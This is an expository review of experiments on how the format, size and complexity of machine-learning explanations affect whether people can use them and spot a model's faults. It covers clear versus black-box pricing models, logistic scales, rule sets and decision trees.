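Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' statistical tables imply a modest gap between the clear and black-box groups of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation. Judging by apartment 11, the mistake itself was probably several hundred thousand dollars. Having any model also did harm here, since all four groups with one priced apartment 12 higher than people without one did. On apartment 11, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, although the clear groups' estimates were further from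 the real price.

In a second experiment, with 750 new participants, the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American ones. This time they predicted in advance that clear models would make people worse at correcting the mistake, and the results supported this prediction. The model now priced apartment 12 at $150,000, and the group with the small clear model gave an average of $146,000.

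In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The difference between clear and black-box models on the two unusual apartments disappeared.

### Testing information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected visual information overload, in which items on a display compete for attention, rather than an overload of working memory. Participants focused on the coefficients might overlook the odd combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants considered each apartment before any coefficients appeared.

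The researchers also suspected anchoring, in which people shift an estimate toward a number they can already see. In the first two experiments, participants set their final price with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those with the small clear model had accurately guessed its prediction for apartment 12, which was too high. Those with black-box models guessed lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. If anchoring affected the final prices, simulating the model well directly hurt people's ability to correct its mistake.

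The fourth experiment removed this anchor by no longer asking participants to guess the model's prediction. All 800 participants had the two-feature model, in its clear or black-box form. For the unusual apartments, half of them also saw a red warning about the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table shows how seeing the coefficients affected participants' correction of the model's prediction for the three-bathroom, 726-square-foot apartment in all four experiments.

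| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of visible coefficients on correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guess of the model's prediction | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, plus the warning | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

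The warning also made participants in general depart further from the model's inflated prices. The pattern was the same for an even stranger apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

Anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain the difference, which persisted when nobody made a guess. The warning's success shows that many participants had trouble noticing the layout but could correct the mistake once they did.

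Overload is only one possible reason for failing to notice. Participants may instead have trusted the model because they could see its coefficients, and so stopped looking. A warning would have helped just as much in that case. The direct evidence on trust is weak. In the first experiment, participants with the small clear model were 0.25 points more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than those with the large black-box model. In the second, there was no significant difference. The researchers did not track participants' eyes or ask them to describe their reasoning, so they could not directly observe what participants paid attention to.

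A simple overload account also predicts that eight coefficients should interfere with correcting the model's mistakes more than two. The group shown eight had the most trouble simulating the model. But in each of the first two experiments, the group whose average price for apartment 12 was closest to the model's saw only two coefficients. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on correcting mistakes, so they left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment. Their tables are less clear-cut, with p-values for that effect on apartment 12 of 0.29, 0.04 and 0.001 in the first three experiments.

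A pilot for the third experiment suggests another explanation. For each apartment, participants estimated the price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. Those shown the small clear model soon began making first estimates closer to its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these participants had absorbed the coefficients. Someone who has adopted $350,000 per bathroom as their own rule will find little to object to in a price of $1.5 million. This would explain why two coefficients were enough to do harm, and why making estimates before seeing the model helped. The fourth experiment cannot separate this explanation from overload, since a warning should help in either case.

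Clear models may have made people worse at telling good predictions from bad ones, or simply more willing to follow any prediction. The first experiment suggests the former, because participants with the small clear model were no more inclined to follow it on ordinary apartments. The third experiment is more ambiguous. It measured weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The preregistered comparison, between the small clear model and the large black-box model, found no significant difference (p = 0.205). But the average weight was 0.64 in both clear groups and 0.55 in the small black-box group, and the overall effect of showing coefficients was significant (p = 0.001). Clear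 models may sometimes make people more willing to follow predictions, whether good or bad.

### What remains of the case for transparency

Defenders of transparency can point out that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They used this to invent apartments that it would overprice. They were examining the model, as the doctors did with the asthma rule, but the participants were pricing one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for faults.

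This is a good defense. The experiments are evidence against showing people coefficients while they make decisions. They do not show that a reviewer whose job is to examine the coefficients would miss a bad one. But the researchers understood regression and were looking for a weakness, so their success in finding one does not show that an ordinary reviewer would find it.

A reviewer who read the coefficients one at a time might well approve them all. A value of $350,000 per bathroom works tolerably well for ordinary apartments but fails when there are more bathrooms than the residents can use, and the reviewer has to imagine such an apartment to find the fault. With the eight-feature model, a reviewer could easily make the opposite error and flag the negative coefficient for total rooms as a fault. That coefficient compensates for the overlap between total rooms and the counts of bedrooms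 and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual inputs, asking them for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding the coefficients until someone requests them. Their experiments partly support the first two suggestions but did not test the third. Warnings can only help with cases that software can detect as unusual. A pneumonia patient with asthma is not especially unusual, so a warning about outliers would probably not have helped anyone find the asthma rule.

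The researchers list other reasons to want clear models. For example, a court may need to confirm that a model does not use race, and a reader can check that from a list of features without predicting anything. The researchers also caution that they tested laypeople in short sessions, with one kind of model and one subject area.

The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes work by Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson on computer-aided detection, which can help people search images such as mammograms for signs of cancer. They found that greater transparency impaired decisions in visual search. This supports the general concern, but it does not replicate the apartment experiments, because searching an image differs from pricing an apartment with a formula.

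### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also go wrong by seeing more in an explanation than it contains. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Participants read explanations of logistic regression or decision tree models that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease.

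Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. The first was the model itself, shown as an equation with its coefficients or a diagram of the decision tree. A feature importance chart used bars to show how much the model relied on each feature overall. A decision surface mapped how one person's prediction would change as two features varied. A counterfactual gave a change that would have reversed the prediction, for example that the person would have been low-risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29. The researchers chose simple models so that every explanation would be faithful and any misunderstanding would come from the reader.

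For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them, so the correct response to the other was "cannot infer". For example, a feature importance chart shows whether glucose is the most important feature, but not whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct when the answer was there | Correct when the answer was missing |
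|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Most participants did not recognize what the explanations left out. They chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.9 times in eight questions, although it was correct four times. They chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, as estimated from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. Treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, these percentages give a d′ of about 0.3, which is very low.

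Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that easily understood explanations are more likely to mislead, but their study gives only limited support for this. Participants did recognize the limits of counterfactuals significantly more often than those of the other three kinds. But the two easiest explanations, the decision surface and the feature importance chart, were not significantly more misleading than the model itself, which was the hardest to understand. Participants who did well on the information in the explanations did about as well as everyone else on the missing information, so understanding an explanation did not protect people from over-interpreting it.

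Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanation contained the answer, those who got it right were more confident than those who got it wrong. When the answer was missing, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who correctly said they could not infer one. This difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for counterfactuals or the decision surface. Overconfidence appeared with the explanation that was hardest to understand and not clearly with the easiest, so ease of understanding alone does not explain it.

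Part of the reversal may come from the answer options. "Cannot infer" sounds much like "I don't know", so people may report less confidence when they choose it, even if they have good reasons. Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident quarter of participants chose it 1.95 times on average, barely more than the overall figure, so people who were unsure in general do not seem to have used it as a default. This does not show how people interpreted the confidence question once they had chosen "cannot infer".

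The study did not test fault detection, but it suggests how a reviewer could miss a model's fault even when the explanation is faithful. A feature importance chart for the pneumonia model would show how much asthma mattered, but not that it lowered the predicted risk. A reviewer who expected asthma to raise the risk could assume the chart showed this and approve the model, whereas the shape plot would show the direction immediately.

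Xuan and colleagues propose pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a feature importance chart with a decision surface, but they did not test such pairs. Pairing would also give reviewers more to read, which advocates of complexity limits want to avoid.

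## The case that format, task and training matter more than size

The same model can be easy or hard to check depending on how its explanation is displayed, what task the reviewer must do with it, and how well the reviewer can read that kind of display. On a third view, these differences are so large that no size limit would hold from one setting to another.

A reviewer could see the pneumonia model's asthma term as the number −0.30, as two levels on a plot, or as the sentence "A history of asthma lowers this patient's predicted risk from 13.6% to 10.5%." The term is the same size in all three formats, but a doctor who has never worked with log odds will learn more from the sentence.

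People who hold this view can agree that reviewers may miss faults even in an explanation with a low complexity score. They are more hopeful about fixing this, because they expect reviewers to find many of the missed faults if given a better display, a better-chosen task or better preparation.

### What the reviewer has to do

After calibrating their score for shape plots, Abdul and colleagues compared three displays that explained models of Boston house prices. The first showed a sparse linear model as bars, and the second showed a full GAM as a grid of curves. The third used both curves and bars to show a COGAM, one of those that had roughly matched the full GAM's accuracy at about the linear model's load. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey, 398 passed a screening test of chart reading. The three groups had 130, 120 and 131 members, which leaves 17 of those who passed unaccounted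 for.

Participants studied a display, knowing it would disappear. They then redrew the curves from memory and set sliders to the bar lengths they remembered. The full GAM took longer to read than the other two displays (p = 0.0043), and participants reproduced it less accurately (p < 0.0001).

Participants then saw the display again while they answered the counterfactual questions, which asked how much the price would change if one factor moved from one value to another. This time they made the smallest errors with the full GAM, larger errors with the COGAM, and the largest with the sparse linear model (p < 0.0001).

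A complexity score gives each display a single number. Here, the score that correctly predicts which display takes longest to read predicts the opposite of the counterfactual results.

Bars may be harder to use than curves because they require more arithmetic. On a curve, a reader finds the heights at the old and new values and subtracts. A bar shows only a slope, so the reader has to multiply it by the change in the factor. If the bar stands for 0.8 per unit and the factor goes from 5 to 8, the output changes by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, or by −2.4 if the bar points the other way. One participant complained that the multipliers relied on them "doing a large portion of the math".

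The size of the advantage is uncertain because Abdul and colleagues describe the error only as the relative difference between a participant's answer and "the model", without saying which model. If they meant the model each participant was shown, the curves were easier to use. If they meant a more accurate model used for all three groups, some of the error came from the linear model's poorer fit, which participants could not have corrected.

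Participants' ratings of their mental effort did not differ significantly between the displays. The average was 5.77 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that everyone found the task demanding and had nothing to compare it with, since each person saw only one display. This is a reason for caution about scores calibrated on ratings. The people who rated single plots for Kruschel and colleagues saw dozens of them and could compare them, but a reviewer with a single model may not notice that its explanation is unusually hard.

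Reviewers normally have the explanation on screen, so the counterfactual questions are closer to their job than the memory test. But both tasks measure how well people use an explanation, and neither involves looking for faults in it.

### How the content appears

Units can matter as much as layout. A GAM for a yes-or-no outcome adds up log odds, and the same step in log odds changes people's risk by different amounts depending on their starting risk. The 0.35 that the pneumonia model adds for an 86-year-old raises a risk of 10.0% by 3.6 percentage points, but it would raise a risk of 50% by 8.7 points. Models of house prices avoid this problem because their contributions are in dollars.

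Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, measured how much trouble the log-odds scale causes. They compared logistic regression with an approximation that works directly in probabilities:

risk ≈ 0.5 + (log odds ÷ 5.2), with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

Dividing each logistic coefficient by 5.2 gives its new value. A given change in a feature then adds the same number of percentage points for everyone, unless the result reaches 0 or 1. On this scale, the age function would add 6.7 points whatever the patient's starting risk.

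The survey showed participants pairs of two-feature models, labeled only A and B, and gave them some worked examples to learn from. One example in the full version of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* raises the second feature from 0 to 2 while the first stays at 0:

| Second feature | Output of A (linear, coefficient −0.483) | Output of B (logistic, coefficient −2.512) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
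| 1 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

In model A, the first step lowers the output by exactly the coefficient, and the second lowers it to its minimum. In model B, the first step lowers the output by 0.425 and the second by 0.068. Getting either figure from −2.512 requires converting between log odds and probabilities.

The researchers sent the survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan, and analyzed the answers of 36. Each participant saw six new cases in which one feature changed, and predicted for both models whether the output would rise or fall and by roughly how much. The share of correct answers about direction was 3 to 16 percentage points higher for the linear version (95% confidence interval), and the share about the size of the change was 23 to 50 points higher. For the logistic model, the most common answer about size was "don't know".

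Both models have three coefficients, so a score that counts coefficients or features would rate them as equally complex. This supports Dervovic and colleagues' explanation that the log-odds scale itself causes the difficulty. It also means a limit calibrated on house prices may not carry over to a model of death or loan default, even if the plots have the same number of bends.

The study probably overstates the problem for a well-informed reviewer, because participants did not know what kind of model they were looking at. Someone who knew that model B was logistic could have worked out the answers with a calculator, which the survey allowed.

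How much the scale matters also depends on the fault. The asthma term had the wrong direction, and people read directions almost as well on the logistic scale. A reviewer would have more trouble with a term that has the right direction but is three times too large.

The linear version rounds every risk below about 7% down to zero, so patients with risks of 2% and 6% would look identical in the pneumonia model. A hospital might send these patients home. On the credit and bankruptcy datasets that Dervovic and colleagues used, the conversion lowered AUC by an estimated 0.003 at most, but AUC is a poor measure of whether the probabilities are right.

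Other researchers have kept the content nearly the same and changed the layout. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked undergraduates to check a language model's step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. These steps may not describe what the model computed, but a student can check whether each one is correct.

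Each student used one of four formats. The baseline was plain text. The second format highlighted the text and revealed one step at a time, the third turned the solution into lines of pseudo-code, and the fourth drew it as a graph with quantities as nodes and operations as links. Every student checked ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. The researchers analyzed results from 125 students after removing four whose average times were extremely short or long.

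| Format | Correct verdicts | Located the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats significantly beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from one another, and no two formats differed significantly in time. (The overall test statistic printed for correct verdicts, step location and time is the same number, 13.12, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the comparisons between pairs of formats are the better guide.)

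The students' verdicts on whether solutions were correct are weak evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study could hardly measure false alarms. Identifying the wrong step is harder to do by luck, and students using the interactive formats scored 13 to 19 points higher on that task than those reading plain text. All the solutions had four to seven steps, so length does not explain the gap.

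The cause is less clear because the interactive formats also placed a summary of the problem beside the solution, gave each variable its own color and added buttons for stepping through the solution. A plain-text version with the same summary and colors might have done as well as the graph.

In a later experiment, a different format did best. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of prompting a language model to lay out its reasoning, and plain step-by-step text gave the best results. Their 50 participants located 95.5% of the planted errors in it and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound solutions. The figures were 57.1% and 19.2% when the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, and 90.5% and 20.8% when it split the problem into smaller questions.

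Participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. The format with a plan got the most votes overall. The format with smaller questions got the most votes for critical evaluation, even though it had the highest false-alarm rate.

Lim and colleagues' study does not refute the 2025 result, because it tested neither graphs nor color-coding, and its six prompts changed the wording and detail of the solutions as well as their structure. Each participant judged only one solution per format, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% come from small samples, probably two in 26 and five in 24. Participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, so a sound version could reveal the error in the next one.

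Together, the two experiments make it hard to recommend a format. They do support the third view's claim that size is not the main factor, because people's accuracy varied widely between explanations of similar length.

### When more to read helps

*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) found that reviewers did better when they were given extra explanations. If size were the main obstacle, the additions should have made them worse. The 30 participants, who ranged from machine learning students to explainability researchers, audited a random forest that used 12 features of each patient to predict acute kidney injury in people hospitalized with COVID-19.

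Participants judged whether the model's predictions for 12 patients were correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. For each patient, the first screen showed one feature attribution. The second added a plot of how the prediction would change if the most important feature varied. The third added Shapley values and a similar plot for another feature. Participants could revise their verdict at each screen and could view charts describing the whole model throughout.

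Accuracy rose from 52.2% on the first screen to 65.8% on the third. Confident answers rose from 23.1% to 35.3%, and "I don't know" answers fell from 12.8% to 5.2%. Since "I don't know" counted against accuracy, some of the improvement could have come from people starting to guess. When those answers are excluded, accuracy still rose from about 60% to 69%.

More material did not always help. Accuracy fell on the second screen for one patient and on the third for another. When Baniecki and colleagues asked about drawbacks, 15 of the 21 people who replied mentioned the risk of cognitive load.

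The design favored the larger set of explanations in two ways. Three experts had looked at 24 patients with all the explanations in view, and the researchers kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most, which selects cases that the full set can settle. Also, no comparison group saw the first screen three times, so part of the gain may have come from having longer to think.

The task is also an imperfect test of whether participants can detect a model's faults. The study counted a prediction as wrong if, for example, the model put the risk at 0.6 and the patient did not develop the injury. But if the model's probabilities are accurate, four in ten such patients will not develop it, and the model may have no fault to find. A participant could understand the explanations perfectly and still fail to identify those patients.

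Even so, the result counts against a simple rule that less is better. Four small charts may suit a reviewer better than one of them alone, particularly if each covers what the others leave out, as Xuan and colleagues proposed.

### Who can read the charts

Only 21% of the people who attempted the COGAM comparison passed its screening, and 23% passed in the calibration study before it. To pass, a person had to score at least 80% on a test of reading line and bar charts after a short tutorial. Both studies recruited only Mechanical Turk workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%.

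Abdul and colleagues concluded that most lay users are not qualified to interpret explanations like these. The figures suggest that many people would struggle, but they don't measure chart-reading skill in the population. Some workers may have rushed or given up. The test was also harder than ordinary chart reading, because the researchers had added questions that required participants to compare several charts and work out the effect of changing several features. By comparison, more than two-thirds of Kruschel and colleagues' participants passed their shorter test on line graphs.

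The COGAM results come from people who passed a screening test. The test included the kind of counterfactual reasoning that the main study scored, so the participants who found curves easiest to use had already shown that they could use them. Those who failed never saw the three displays, and they might have done better with bars or equally badly with all three. A size limit calibrated on the people who passed is a limit for skilled chart readers, and a hospital that applied it to all its staff would be assuming that they read charts as well as the participants did.

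A hospital could instead test its reviewers before giving them a model to approve. This takes less work than redesigning every explanation, and it suits a one-time review by a small team. But the test would have to use the same kind of tasks as the review, because the JPMorgan participants had difficulty with log odds despite their professional experience with machine learning.

Training is the part of the third view with the least support here. Most of these experiments began with instructions or practice examples, but none randomly assigned people to be trained or not. A low pass rate shows that skill varies, which suggests that teaching might help, but not how much people improve with teaching or whether better chart readers find more faults.

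### Shifting a limit or abolishing it

Defenders of complexity limits can reasonably reply that a better format raises the limit without removing it. If reviewers can reliably check ten plots in one format and twenty in a better one, forty may still be too many. To show that size doesn't matter, critics would need evidence that reviewers in some format stay accurate however much they have to read, and none of these experiments provides it.

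The COGAM result seems harder for a defender of load scores to explain, since the display with the higher load produced better counterfactual answers. But the load score was based on the time people spent memorizing displays. A score designed for counterfactual questions could count the calculations a reader has to do, including each multiplication the bars require. The sparse linear model might then no longer score as the simplest display, so the defender can attribute the result to the choice of score without giving up on scoring displays.

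Under this reply, there is no universal limit, so a developer would have to specify the task, format and reviewers to judge whether an explanation is simple enough. Four formats, four tasks and three groups of reviewers would give 48 combinations to calibrate. If each needed as many participants as the COGAM calibration study, which had 305, developers would need more than 14,000 people who could pass the screening.

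Researchers would have much less to measure if format and size affected accuracy independently. If graphs raised accuracy by ten points at every length, for example, researchers could measure that gain once and apply it everywhere. But if graphs helped with short solutions and became hard to follow in long ones, researchers would have to measure how accuracy changes with length for each format.

To test whether format matters more than size, an experiment has to vary the two independently, as comparisons of decision tables with trees and rules have done. The experiments described here did not. Every logistic model had two features, the mathematics solutions all had similar lengths, and the kidney-injury audit added new kinds of explanation whenever it added more to read. In the COGAM comparison, the number of curves changed along with the format.

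## Whether added complexity causes mistakes or only delay

A more complex explanation could make reviewers less accurate or only slower. If complexity causes mistakes, people may be unable to check a large explanation reliably, however long they spend on it. If it only slows them down, they can still check a large explanation given enough time, and limiting complexity only limits how long the check takes.

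Experiments have produced different results on whether added complexity causes mistakes or only slows people down, partly because researchers gave participants different instructions, tasks and sizes of model. Nearly all tested whether people could use an explanation, not whether they could find a fault in it.

### Rules about aliens

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments on rule sets, each with 150 Mechanical Turk workers. Three experiments were about recipes for aliens and three about medicines for them. They built on *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which used the same kind of aliens but asked only verification questions. In that earlier study, almost every increase in complexity made people slower.

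One of Lage and colleagues' examples is a rule set with two lines:

| Line | When it applies | What the alien wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The alien is calm, or it is nodding in sunny weather | Spices, or vegetables together with grains |
| 2 | The weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or the alien is calm | Dairy or vegetables |

Here is an invented example of a verification question about these rules. An alien is nodding and grumpy, and the weather is sunny. The system recommends cinnamon and rice, which a dictionary next to the rules lists as a spice and a grain. The question is whether the alien will be satisfied. Line 1 applies because the alien is nodding and the weather is sunny, so the alien wants either a spice or a vegetable with a grain. Cinnamon is a spice, so the answer is yes.

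A simulation question would leave out the meal and ask the participant to choose one. A counterfactual question would keep the meal and change one observation. For example, if the weather changes to rainy, line 1 no longer applies and line 2 does, because the alien is grumpy. The alien now wants dairy or vegetables, and the meal has neither, so the answer changes.

Lage and colleagues wrote the rule sets by hand to control three kinds of complexity, and tested each kind once with recipes and once with medicines. The first was size. Rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output had 2 or 5 terms, such as "dairy" and "vegetables".

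The second kind of complexity was the number of cognitive chunks, the intermediate concepts that a reader has to work out before applying a rule. In one of Narayanan and colleagues' rule sets, for example, an alien checking the news or coughing counts as "windy", and other lines use that word. Lage and colleagues' rule sets had 1, 3 or 5 chunks. In half of them, each chunk had a name like this, and in the other half the full condition was written out wherever it was needed. The third was repetition, the number of times each relevant observation appeared in the rules.

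The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of complexity on response time, in seconds per question. The researchers counted only correct answers.

| Change | Medicines | Recipes | Whole range tested | Total, medicines | Total, recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.17 | 1.01 | 2 to 10 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| One more output term | 2.35 | 1.57 | 2 to 5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| One more cognitive chunk | 6.04 | 5.88 | 1 to 5 | 24.2 | 23.5 |
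| One more repetition | 1.90 | 0.88 | 2 to 5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

Going from 2 lines to 10 adds 8 × 1.17 = 9.4 seconds with medicines, while going from 1 chunk to 5 adds 4 × 6.04 = 24.2 seconds. Chunks had a significant effect with both topics, but repetition did not have one with either. Lage and colleagues write that lines and output terms had a significant effect only with recipes, but their p-values suggest that they swapped the two topics. The p-value for lines was 0.00001 with medicines and 0.003 with recipes, and the significance threshold was about 0.0008 after correction for the number of tests.

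An extra chunk added more time than an extra line, probably because the researchers made every chunk necessary for the answer, while participants could skip a line once they saw that it did not apply. One second per line is therefore a poor guide to how long an audit takes, since someone looking for a faulty rule has to read every line properly.

Naming the chunks slowed people by 13 seconds with medicines and 8 seconds with recipes. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help by shortening the lines. They suggest that named chunks may make a rule set harder to scan, or that people prefer to find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones. A developer who defines new terms to tidy up a rule set could therefore make it slower to use.

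### Accuracy in the alien experiments

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Based on estimates converted from log odds, someone who answers 90% of questions correctly would be expected to drop to 89% when going from 1 chunk to 5, and to rise to between 90% and 92% when going from 2 lines to 10.

These estimates don't rule out a modest effect. Judging by the p-values, the results for chunks are compatible with a fall in accuracy from 90% to about 85%, which would mean 50% more mistakes. The effect of output terms came closest to significance. Going from 2 terms to 5 lowered the same person's expected accuracy to about 86% with both topics (p = 0.011 and 0.077). Neither result is significant at the corrected threshold, but accuracy fell in both experiments, which used different people, so longer outputs may well cause some mistakes.

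The type of question had a much clearer effect. Participants were significantly less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions in five of the six experiments, even though they spent 9 to 21 seconds longer on them. In the experiment on the size of medicine rules, a participant who got 90% of simulation questions right would be expected to get 96% of verification questions right, but only 69% of counterfactual questions.

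A counterfactual question in effect requires two verifications, one before the change and one after, but this explains only part of the gap. A person who gets each verification right 96% of the time, independently, would answer the counterfactual question correctly 92% of the time. Participants seem to have also had difficulty imagining the change or comparing the two results, and taking longer did not eliminate it.

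### Larger tables, trees and rule sets

An older experiment found that larger models did cause more mistakes. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested business students who had never used these formats. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence.

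According to a summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), larger models led to less accurate answers, longer response times and lower confidence. Decision tables gave the best results on all three measures. The student participants also found questions about a model's logic considerably harder than classifying a case.

This is evidence for both the first and the third view, since size and format each made a difference. The task also matters, because a reader judging whether two models are equivalent has to compare everything in them and cannot skip the parts that do not apply to one case. Size also affected accuracy in the apartment-price experiments, where participants guessed the model's predictions less accurately from eight coefficients than from two.

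### Counting operations

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested a proxy for complexity that applies to several types of model. The proxy is the number of operations a computer performs to produce one prediction, including arithmetic and true-or-false tests. In a decision tree, each test on the path adds three operations and the final leaf adds two, so a prediction that takes five tests needs 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations.

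They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, another online platform for paid studies. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two to five features. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and sum, which required only arithmetic.

For each model, participants first did a simulation task, in which they worked out the model's output for one case. They then gave its output after one input had changed, with their earlier calculations in view but no blanks to fill in. All outputs were yes or no, and Slack and colleagues chose the cases so that guessing would give 50% accuracy on either question. They analyzed the answers of 930 people who said they had tried their best and who had passed a simple addition test.

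| Model | Simulation correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These scores are low for tasks that come with full instructions. If everyone who could not work out the answer guessed and was right half the time, about 54% of participants could simulate the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the neural network. With the changed input, accuracy on the neural network was not significantly better than chance.

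Slack and colleagues had predicted that more operations would mean longer times and lower accuracy. Times did rise with the number of operations for all the models, and some people spent more than 30 minutes simulating a neural network. Accuracy fell clearly only for decision trees, with no clear trend within logistic regressions or within neural networks. In the paper's abstract, however, Slack and colleagues state that accuracy falls as operations increase, without limiting the claim to decision trees.

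Comparing types of model does not show whether added complexity causes mistakes either. Every neural network needed more operations than any of the logistic regressions, so the neural networks' lower scores could come from the extra operations or from something else about neural networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle with more than 100 operations, but the only models in the study that needed that many were neural networks. They point out that further work would have to separate the two explanations.

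A count of operations also weights them all equally, so comparing a number with a threshold counts as much as multiplying decimals, which is much harder for a person. This could be one reason the count predicted accuracy only for trees, where the operations are all similar.

### Small trees that mainly cost time

Two other experiments with decision trees had results closer to those of the alien experiments. In the larger one, reported in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked data-mining researchers, other IT specialists and students about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as birds and mammals. Sixty-nine people did the first task and 52 completed the others.

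| Task | Correct answers | Mean seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 |
| Say which features would have to change to move an animal into another class | 87.7% | 27.3 |
| Find an unusual property of animals in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 |

Piltaver and colleagues found that the most important factor was how far down the tree a person had to read to answer the question. When people classified an animal, reading further down significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons but had no effect on accuracy. In the other three tasks, accuracy was consistently lower when the answer was deeper in the tree, but the differences were not statistically significant. The number of leaves affected time less than depth did.

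This fits Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the length of one calculation. For a reviewer who checks individual predictions, path length is therefore a better guide to the work involved than the number of leaves.

Participants were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a statement that contained a negation. Piltaver and colleagues report that this wording had a greater effect than adding leaves or branches to the decision tree, or placing the answer deeper in it.

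Accuracy was lowest on the task most like an audit. Participants had to find an exception, such as birds that do not fly, which could be anywhere in the tree. The number of leaves mattered more in this task than in the others because people had to scan the whole tree. Data-mining experts got 89% right and students 64%. The exceptions were true facts about animals, not faults in the model, and the task had only eight questions, so the results are at best suggestive evidence of how well people detect faults.

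*Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (Zhang, Hall and colleagues, 2022) reports the other experiment, in which 57 psychology students at Cardiff University used seven measurements of a wine to predict which of two regions it came from. Some students had no decision tree, and the rest had one that approximated an AI model's predictions and was one, two or three levels deep. Students with a tree were more accurate than those without one, but accuracy was very similar across the three depths. Students took about three times as long to decide with the deepest tree as with the shallowest.

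This does not prove that depth causes no mistakes. Each group had only about 14 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Deeper trees also usually match the original model on more cases, so students who followed their tree perfectly should have done better with three levels than with one. Equal scores could mean that students made more mistakes in following the deeper tree, and that these offset its advantage.

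Students with deeper trees also trusted the AI more, although they predicted the wines' regions no better. Zhang, Hall and colleagues suggest that some may have justified their effort by deciding that the system deserved it. If reviewers do the same, a long explanation could make them more willing to approve a model without making them better at checking it.

### Why the results differ

People can usually make fewer mistakes by answering more slowly. When experimenters tell participants to be accurate and set no time limit, added complexity will therefore affect response times more than accuracy.

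Lage and colleagues told participants that accuracy was their primary goal and speed their secondary goal. The researchers believe that, because of this instruction, complexity slowed participants down more than it reduced their accuracy. Zhang, Hall and colleagues give the same explanation for their results.

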